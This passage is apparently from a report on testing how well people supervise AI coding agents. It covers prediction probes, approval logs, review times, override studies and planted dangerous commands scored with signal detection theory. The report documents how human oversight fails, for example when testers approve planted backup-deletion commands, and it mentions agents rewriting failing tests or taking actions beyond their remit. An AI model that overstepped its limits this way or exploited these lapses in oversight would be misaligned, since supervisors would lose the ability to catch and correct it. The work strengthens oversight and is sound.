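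Asking people to explain their predictions helps, but the explanations can be too vague to test. More than 50 of Popowski and colleagues' participants described adding features to their theory when practice questions contradicted it. They often ended up with only a list of features, such as views, retweets, date and mentions of Trump or Biden. Without an account of how the features combine, such a theory is hard to refute and nearly useless for prediction.

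The experiment used a single session and algorithms that never changed, and choosing between two posts is much easier than predicting an agent's next step. Its conditions may still help predict which habits supervisors will miss. A habit of running the tests after every edit is easy to notice and describe, but one that depends on a combination of file type, earlier errors and conversation length probably isn't.

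What supervisors see also affects which of an agent's habits they notice. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game it had learned by trial and error. Participants saw maps of what the agent was attending to, the rewards it predicted for each move, both, or neither. The agent had learned while still making exploratory moves and remained cautious as a result, a quirk the researchers called paranoia. According to the conference version of the study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the rewards. People who saw the attention maps could more easily notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it predicted it would die.

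### Asking about changed inputs

A rare exception may take hundreds of sessions to occur, so a tester who wants to know whether a supervisor understands it can instead ask a counterfactual question, such as "If this setting were off, would the agent still ask first?" The tester can check the answer by changing the setting in a safe copy of the system and running the agent.

Researchers who study explanations of language models have turned this into a standard test, which they call counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out in two phases. A model M has given the answer y to an input x. A predictor P, which may be a person or another model, sees both and then predicts what M will answer to a changed input x′, first without and then with M's explanation e of its original answer:

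ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

If people's predictions are right more often with the explanation than without it, the explanation has helped. The same comparison could show whether a coding agent's plan or summary helps its supervisor predict what the agent will do next.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. After learning how the model had answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", for example, a participant might have to predict its answer for a sports car. With the model's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. That seems generous, since a gain of two points could easily be chance with 100 questions of each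 of seven types. The rise in confidence is far larger and could do harm if it happened to a supervisor. Some participants changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers changed the questions. When the researchers only swapped words such as "all" and "some", participants were right 82% of the time even without an explanation, largely because they could assume that the model would repeat its answer. When a change contradicted something that the original question took for granted, participants were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A tester could therefore make the same supervisor appear to understand the agent well or poorly by choosing different counterfactuals.

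Because human participants are expensive, many studies use a second language model as the predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each type of explanation and justifies this by citing an established correlation between such predictors' scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. In Hong and Roth's study, however, the model judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

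Models used as stand-ins for people also differ in how explanations affect them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five predictor models of varying strength. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A supervisor who already knows an agent well might likewise predict it less accurately after reading its explanation, but this is a guess, because the predictors in the study were models.

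### Freezing the task, or asking while it runs

If a supervisor wrongly predicts the agent's next action, that answer alone can't show whether they misunderstood the agent or had lost track of the run. Human-factors researchers have long used broader sets of questions. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions covering all three levels of situation awareness. The tester checks the answers against the simulator's records.

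With a coding agent, the questions might be which file the agent is editing, why the last test failed and what the agent will do next. A supervisor who can't name the file has lost track of the run, while one who gets only the third question wrong more likely has a poor working model of the agent. SAGAT blanks the screen, so it partly tests memory, but supervisors rarely need to remember which file is open because they can look.

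Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) with air traffic controllers. The displays stay on and the task keeps running while the tester asks whether the operator is ready for a question, then asks it and times the answer. A long wait before the operator accepts suggests a heavy workload. A slow answer once the question is asked suggests the operator had to search for the information. SPAM looks better suited to supervising agents than the other method, since knowing where to look in a long log is an advantage. Both methods come from aviation and air traffic control, and their use with AI agents is mostly an extrapolation.

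*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much time such questions take. In the study, 25 pairs of people reproduced a route on a map, with one partner guiding the other by text. When the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, each participant spent 10 to 20 seconds saying aloud what they were doing, what they thought their partner intended and what the team was trying to achieve. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, so the three interruptions took at most about 4% of the time. Afterwards, participants went back over every action, using their earlier answers as reminders. A supervisor could do the same after an agent's run, though by then they would know how it ended.

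### Comparing the two models on paper

Gaps in a working model can sometimes be found without questioning anyone. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) describe a method for checking whether a machine's interface and manual give the operator enough information to do a given task. They draw the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that move it between states. They draw the understanding an operator would get from the manual in the same way. Then they run the two diagrams together and look at every pair of states that can occur.

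A pair is an error state if the operator's diagram shows the machine in a condition that it isn't in. The method also finds blocking, where the machine can make a move that has no counterpart in the operator's diagram. Both are likely when the machine changes state without showing it. Applied to the database example, the method would work like this:

1. The machine has two states, "asks first" and "doesn't ask". The supervisor's diagram has only "asks first".
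2. The two start in agreement.
3. An earlier task turns the setting off, and nothing on the screen shows it.
4. The machine is now in "doesn't ask" while the supervisor's diagram is still in "asks first". This pair is an error state.

The method finds the error even if it would occur only once in 400 sessions, because it examines every reachable pair, however rarely each comes up. Software can do the checking for large systems. Degani and Heymann applied the method to the autopilot of a modern airliner.

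Nobody can draw a complete diagram of this kind for a language model, but the software around the model follows fixed rules about which commands need approval, which folders are off limits and what each mode permits. An organisation could compare those rules with its instructions to supervisors to find what a supervisor who had learned the instructions perfectly would still get wrong. Finding out what a particular supervisor believes would still require a probe.

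### Where the test breaks down

Asking supervisors about a behaviour draws their attention to it. A supervisor who was just asked how likely the agent is to delete a file will probably watch for deletions for the next few minutes, and may watch the whole run more closely in case another question comes. Testing may therefore make supervisors look better informed than they usually are. Testers can limit the effect by asking rarely and at unpredictable times. They can also leave some runs free of questions and compare how quickly supervisors step in during runs with and without questions.

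The choice of what counts as one action is partly arbitrary, and it changes the score. It is easy to predict that an agent will run a command, but nearly impossible to predict the command's exact text. If a tester splits one action into four equally likely versions, the supervisor's surprise rises by 2 bits each time the agent takes it, even if the versions make no practical difference. Researchers often choose categories for convenience. Jha and colleagues predicted only high-level tools in the household simulator, because one of the methods they compared needed a fixed list of actions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) checks whether open-ended text contains particular information the person would expect, because nobody can list every output that person would consider possible. For supervision, a sensible rule is to separate two actions only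 if the supervisor would respond to them differently. Even then, scores that use different categories are not comparable.

A high overall score can hide a supervisor's failure to predict the steps that matter. If 95 of an agent's 100 steps are routine, a supervisor who predicts all of those and only one of the other five scores 96%. Chen and colleagues' map task had five kinds of action, but about 63% of the actions in the larger part of the data were messages, so someone who always predicted a message would have been right most of the time. Reporting the consequential steps separately would solve this if there were enough of them, but there may be too few to give a reliable result. Counterfactual questions can supply more. Testers who track a supervisor's scores over time, perhaps to raise an alarm when they worsen, also need to keep the mix of steps constant, because a week of routine tasks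 would otherwise look like an improvement.

Predicting what an agent will do also differs from judging whether it is right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied judgements of correctness in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. BERT's predictions suggested that people do so more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

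They then compared the estimated beliefs with the real performance of eight models. When all mistakes counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer was so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. People who had seen it get one question right tended to expect too much of it on others. The scores in the second case differed little, with the best model at only 0.392, the beliefs were estimated with BERT, and all eight models are now old. Still, the study shows how a more capable system can be harder to judge when mistakes are serious.

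Vafa and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the model's answers, and a supervisor may be good at the task they did set but bad at predicting answers, or the reverse. Popowski and colleagues similarly note, about their own results, that people often need to know more about a system's inner workings to detect its errors than to predict its usual behaviour. A supervisor who gives a 90% chance that the agent will rewrite a failing test, and is right, gets an excellent prediction score even if they then approve the rewrite without seeing anything wrong with it.

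## What approvals, interruptions and review time reveal

Prediction probes take up supervisors' time and may change how closely they watch. The software that runs an agent already records much of what its supervisor does, such as which actions they approve, how long they take, what they open before deciding and when they stop a run. An organisation can analyse these logs for every session, including old ones, without asking supervisors anything. But the logs don't show how well a supervisor understands the agent's behaviour. For example, a supervisor who approves a rewritten test leaves the same entry whether or not they read it.

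### Approval rates

A rising approval rate may mean that a supervisor has stopped examining requests. It may also mean that the agent's requests have become more sensible, or that the work has become more routine.

Comparing different kinds of decision helps a little. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. As a group, then, they are willing to refuse when a decision seems to merit it. Anthropic infers that many of them approve permission prompts by reflex, an idea it tested separately in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The approval figures alone are weaker evidence. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to the prompts, and it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users may also reject a plan simply to get a better version, since a plan covers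 a whole task and nearly always leaves room for improvement.

The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the supervisor. Claude Code's users can write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so their logs contain few approvals or refusals.

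Such rules can change the approval rate even when the supervisor's judgement stays the same. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 prompts, and 600 of those approvals are for running the tests. The user then writes a rule that always allows the tests. The user now approves 370 of the remaining 400 prompts, so the approval rate falls from 97% to 92.5%. The user looks more careful but has judged every request as before. A rule broad enough to cover dangerous commands can raise the approval rate, because it removes prompts the user might have refused. Anyone who tracks approval rates should therefore also count the actions that ran without a prompt.

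Approval rates are more useful broken down by type of action than averaged. If a supervisor refuses deletions no more often than test runs, their approvals carry almost no information about the action. This pattern could still be innocent, because the agent may have deleted only temporary files.

### Review time and complexity

Supervisors who read what they approve should take longer over larger changes. Suppose one reviewer spends 20 seconds on a 10-line change and five minutes on a 500-line change, while a colleague spends 15 seconds on the first and 20 seconds on the second. The colleague would have to read the larger change at 25 lines a second. Nobody reads code that fast, so the colleague is probably approving large changes unread.

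But the 500 lines might all come from renaming one variable, or the colleague might have read them earlier in another window. People can also decide quickly because a request comes at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. Long review times are just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully, trying to remember what the agent was doing, or away from the desk.

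The fullest evidence on review under rising output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it enters the product. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

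| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for thorough review and approved the rest with little scrutiny, or they may have read the code and found nothing wrong. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through automated review and approval, so part of the fall in human review was due to policy rather than inattention.

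He and colleagues looked for signs that more bad code was getting through and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but accept that such measures miss slower damage. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people who no longer read the code may be slow to notice.

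The same data show how misleading elapsed time can be. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, so some of the extra time may reflect closer attention, but much of it could be waiting. Across the company, the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because fewer pull requests received a written human comment, rather than because reviewers were catching up. Among those that did receive one, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

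This was one company, and an unusually enthusiastic user of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for those with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

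### Looking for more information

Before deciding, a supervisor can open the full log, run a test or ask the agent why it proposed the action. The share of decisions preceded by at least one such check is a simple measure of how often supervisors seek evidence. If that share falls, the supervisor may be relying on the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, argue that more automation gives people fewer occasions to seek evidence.

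Less checking can also mean that the supervisor has learned how the agent behaves and has less need to look things up, or that the approval prompt now displays the changed lines, which the supervisor used to have to open. More checking is ambiguous too, because a supervisor who has lost track of a run has to look up nearly everything. Separating routine decisions from unusual ones helps, because a supervisor whose working model has improved should check less often before routine actions but still check before unusual ones. If checking falls equally for both, there is more reason to worry.

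Logs should count a supervisor's answers to the agent's questions separately from checks the supervisor starts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A supervisor who answers all these questions will have many logged interactions even if they never check anything on their own initiative.

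Eye trackers can record evidence-seeking that involves no clicks. One measure is gaze transition entropy, which captures how unpredictable a person's next glance is, given where they are looking now:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of glances that fall on area i of the screen, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the next glance after area i goes to area j. Suppose the screen shows the agent's request, its log and the changed files. A supervisor who always cycles through them in that order has a transition entropy of zero. One who follows the order 80% of the time and goes the other way 20% of the time has 0.72 bits, and one who is equally likely to go either way has 1 bit. All three give each area a third of their glances, so a count of glances would not distinguish them.

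Low entropy may reflect a disciplined check or a routine the supervisor goes through without thinking before clicking "approve". High entropy may mean that the supervisor doesn't know where to look, or is investigating something that really is odd. Redesigning the screen will also change the entropy, so it makes sense to compare supervisors only with their own earlier behaviour on similar tasks and the same layout.

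The evidence for gaze measures in general is encouraging but limited. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review of 25 studies from fields such as driving, healthcare and process control. Eye-movement measures, including how long people looked at things, tracked direct tests of situation awareness more reliably than brain recordings or heart rate did. The studies were often small, some with fewer than 20 people. These results do not establish that transition entropy in particular works, and applying it to people who supervise AI agents is an extrapolation.

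### Overrides and the reasons people give

An override occurs when an automated check flags an action and the supervisor allows it anyway. More overrides may mean that the supervisor has stopped taking warnings seriously, or that the check is raising more false alarms. Evidence from medicine is useful because experts can review patients' records and judge whether each override made sense.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues studied 24,849 software warnings about dangerous drug combinations, shown to clinicians at 36 primary care practices. Clinicians overrode 60% of them. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate, even in this group. The other 32% included overrides involving combinations that could cause heart problems or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

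The reasons clinicians entered were a poor guide to what they did next. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician selected "will monitor as recommended", but patients' records showed that the monitoring took place in only 35.5% of these cases. In another 80 cases the clinician chose "other" and gave no explanation, but the researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 87.5% of these. The comparison is not quite fair, since a possible reason is easier to find than a completed blood test. Still, an organisation that required supervisors to pick a reason for each override would learn little from the reasons alone.

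Logs can sometimes help distinguish between explanations that predict different patterns. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used records from 112 clinicians to compare two explanations for ignored alerts. If clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded, those who receive more alerts per visit should accept a smaller share. If they become desensitised to an alert, they should accept it less often the longer it has been in use.

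The records fitted overload better than a decline in responsiveness over time. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues had over a million alerts, so they used repetition as a rough substitute for judging which were useful. The number of patients clinicians had made no clear difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time, although that test covered only six reminders. With an agent, the same approach would mean checking whether approval rates depend on the number of prompts per session, on repeated prompts, or on how long the supervisor has used the agent.

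### Are interruptions better aimed, or is there less supervision?

In Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, newer Claude Code users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

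Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed their method of supervision. Instead of approving every step, they let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. The reasons for interrupting give this some support, as the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had simply received enough help. (Claude classified the reasons.)

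Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall may not mean that staff were supervising well, because if the agent was making fewer mistakes, they would have had less to correct however well they were watching.

The less flattering interpretation is that experienced users supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The figure is correct, but it is weak evidence that they supervise less, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and most turns may need no interruption.

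Users who switch to automatic approval give up their chance to refuse individual actions. If each turn contains five permission prompts and a user has a 3% chance of refusing each one, about 14% of turns include a refusal (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). If refusals do not count as interruptions, a user who switches to automatic approval and interrupts in an extra 4% of turns is stopping the agent less often overall. This calculation is rough because refusals probably cluster and many actions need no permission.

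Experienced users may also interrupt more per turn because more happens in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about five agent actions per prompt in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. Combined with the interruption rates, that gives one interruption per 100 actions for novices and 0.75 for experts. But after controlling for the kind of work, its value and several other factors, Anthropic found only 9% more actions for each step up a five-level scale of expertise, or 41% from bottom to top (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). With that figure, interruptions per action rise by about 28% instead of falling. Neither result is reliable, partly because expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code.

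Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each step largely because that is the product's default.

More detailed logs would not resolve this unless someone also judged which turns deserved an interruption. In the invented figures below, both supervisors interrupt 9% of turns, the same rate as Anthropic's experienced users.

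| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turns that deserved an interruption | 40 | 200 |
| Interrupted, and deserved it | 36 | 60 |
| Interrupted, but did not deserve it | 54 | 30 |
| Total interruptions | 90 | 90 |

Supervisor A caught 90% of the turns that needed stopping, and supervisor B caught 30%. Reviewing only their interruptions would make B look better, because 67% of B's were justified, compared with 40% of A's. Reviewing the turns they let through would show that B missed 140 mistakes and A missed four.

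An organisation could therefore have experts judge a random sample of uninterrupted turns, much as Slight and colleagues judged overridden alerts. In a sample of 200, the experts would expect to find about 31 missed mistakes for supervisor B and one for supervisor A. The method works less well when mistakes are rare. If only one turn in 1,000 deserved an interruption, a sample of 200 would most likely contain none, even if the supervisor had missed every one.

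## Planting known errors to see whether they are caught

When only one turn in 1,000 deserves an interruption, an organisation may wait a long time to find out whether its supervisors would notice. It can find out sooner by planting errors, which are known bad actions that a tester makes harmless and shows to the supervisor as if the agent had proposed them. Because the tester knows the action is bad, nobody has to work out afterwards whether the supervisor was right to refuse it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in agents' output, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining.

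### Building and planting the error

Suppose a coding agent asks to run a test suite. Software that tests the supervisor changes the approval prompt to show a command to delete the database backups. The deletion never runs. If the supervisor approves it, the software runs the test suite instead. If they refuse, the software explains the substitution and shows them the real request. It records the decision, how long it took and what the supervisor opened first. Supervisors can know that they will be tested, but not when. Asking why they refused also helps, since someone who was about to stop the run anyway hasn't caught the planted error.

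Errors that test a reviewer well are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors, ten to a paper, to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them easily. Better ones deleted text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Someone testing an agent's supervisor could similarly remove the backup step from a plan to change a database.

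Scoring is simple when the supervisor can only approve or refuse, and harder when they review a longer piece of work. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted 36 errors in a paper written by an agent and gave reviewers an hour to find what was wrong with it. The researchers then needed separate rules for matching the reviewers' comments to the planted errors. Supervisors who do well on one kind of task may do badly on the other. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether developers who carefully review an agent's code look as closely at the actions it asks to take.

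The debrief matters because a planted error is false evidence about the agent. A supervisor who never learns that the deletion was a test may conclude that this agent deletes backups. The test would then have damaged the working model it was meant to check.

### Hits and false alarms

If testers count only the planted errors a supervisor refuses, someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score. Signal detection theory deals with this by counting both hits (refused errors) and false alarms (refused harmless requests). In these invented figures, each supervisor sees 20 planted errors and 980 harmless requests.

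| Supervisor | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 980 of 980 (100%) | 0 | – |
| Refuses half at random | 10 of 20 (50%) | 490 of 980 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Quick to refuse | 16 of 20 (80%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Slow to refuse | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 980 (0.3%) | 2.49 | 1.50 |

Sensitivity is the ability to tell bad requests from harmless ones. The criterion is how suspicious a request has to look before the supervisor refuses it. The usual formulas are:

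d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Anyone who refuses both kinds of request equally often has a sensitivity of zero. (At exactly 100%, z is infinite, so testers adjust such rates slightly before using the formulas.)

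The last two supervisors are equally sensitive by this measure, yet one misses four errors and the other misses 12. Training in recognising dangerous commands might do little for the one who misses 12, who needs to become more willing to refuse a command when they only suspect a problem. That willingness may depend on whether their manager complains about delays.

The formula for d′ assumes that bad requests vary in how suspicious they look about as much as harmless ones do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found evidence against this assumption in airport screening. When 31 security officers followed instructions to reject bags more readily, d′ fell, although a change of criterion should leave sensitivity alone. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for unequal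 variation:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

With s set to 0.5, as they suggest, the quick supervisor scores 2.10 and the slow one 1.41, so the two no longer look equally able. Planted errors in an agent's work probably vary a lot in difficulty too, which is a reason to report both measures. A test that records only hits doesn't provide enough data to calculate either one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI.

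### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

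Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that it allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

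The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for the check's mistakes.

The overall rate has a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, which is narrow because there were so many testers. It is less clear how well the rate applies to developers at work. The testers weren't risking projects of their own, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. People probably protect their own code better than a vendor's, though we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

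Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The company reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and the drop may not be due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the timing. If the command always appeared after half an hour, for example, the testers who clicked fastest would have seen the most prompts by then, and they were probably also the least careful.

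Even if the decline is real, the testers may have become less willing to refuse any command, rather than worse at recognising danger. Suppose they refused 4% of harmless commands early in the session. If that rate stayed the same, their sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.80 to 0.11. If it dropped to 0.7%, their sensitivity stayed at 0.80.

Independent scrutiny has been limited. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions and pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

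Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. The closest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants encountered actions that went beyond what the agent should have been doing. The human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 such actions that appeared in permission prompts and refused the rest (about 60%). Participants who had written a permission policy beforehand refused only 33% of those that reached them. They may have trusted the policy to handle anything risky, or it may already have stopped the most obvious cases. This analysis was exploratory, and the tasks differed from Anthropic's. Still, the gap between 14% and 60% suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on the actions and the setting.

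### What airports have learned

Airport security has much more experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe how the machine notifies screeners when they catch or miss a projected threat, and when they raise an alarm when none was projected. Schwaninger and Wales trace the method's basic principles to earlier suggestions for people who monitored radar or inspected industrial goods.

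The best evidence that such tests measure real detection ability comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in these tests. On average, screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, and a screener one standard deviation better at catching projected threats would have found it in roughly 85%.

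However, projected threats were easier to catch than real items, so a screener who catches 90% of them shouldn't expect to catch 90% of real threats. Some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visual artifacts in one in six images, although these had only a small effect on detection. A planted command could also look artificial if it mentioned a folder that doesn't exist in the project.

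Average catch rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, and the data can't separate the two. Anyone testing supervisors of agents should therefore keep writing new errors and retire the ones that nearly everyone catches.

Frequent tests can lead people to dismiss real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projected threat. Similarly, a supervisor who refuses an agent's command and sees no message about a test might decide that the command was fine.

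Airports often lack false-alarm rates too. The machines in this study recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, often for harmless reasons such as an oversized bottle of liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend measuring sensitivity in threat image projection, rather than the hit rate alone. Measuring sensitivity should be easier with agents, because testers can plant requests they know to be harmless alongside the dangerous ones.

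### Why rare errors get through

People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this for people looking for objects in images in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, and called performance on rare targets "disturbingly inaccurate". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

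Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in newly trained security officers. Sterchi and colleagues note that when targets are rare, people make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which suggests a shift in their criterion for reporting a target.

The rarity of harmful commands could explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment, even if the supervisors weren't tired. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But fatigue is also plausible. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A short break should help a tired supervisor, but it would do less for one who has learned to expect harmless commands.

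Planting errors makes them less rare, which may keep supervisors alert. In the 2013 study, officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many prohibited items. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they did better on the fourth set and the improvement lasted into the fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect of rarity, including making people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

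A supervisor who sees several planted errors a day may therefore catch more errors than a supervisor who never sees any. An organisation that measures a high catch rate and then stops planting errors can't assume that the rate will last. The improvement also may not extend to other kinds of error. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people who look for common and rare targets at the same time miss the rare kind more often. If testers plant mostly deletions, supervisors may stay poor at noticing that an agent is about to publish a password. These studies concern images, so applying them to commands and code is an extrapolation.

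### How many errors are enough

A supervisor who catches five of ten planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. That range is too wide to show whether the supervisor catches most errors or misses most of them.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 of 40 | 35% to 65% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |

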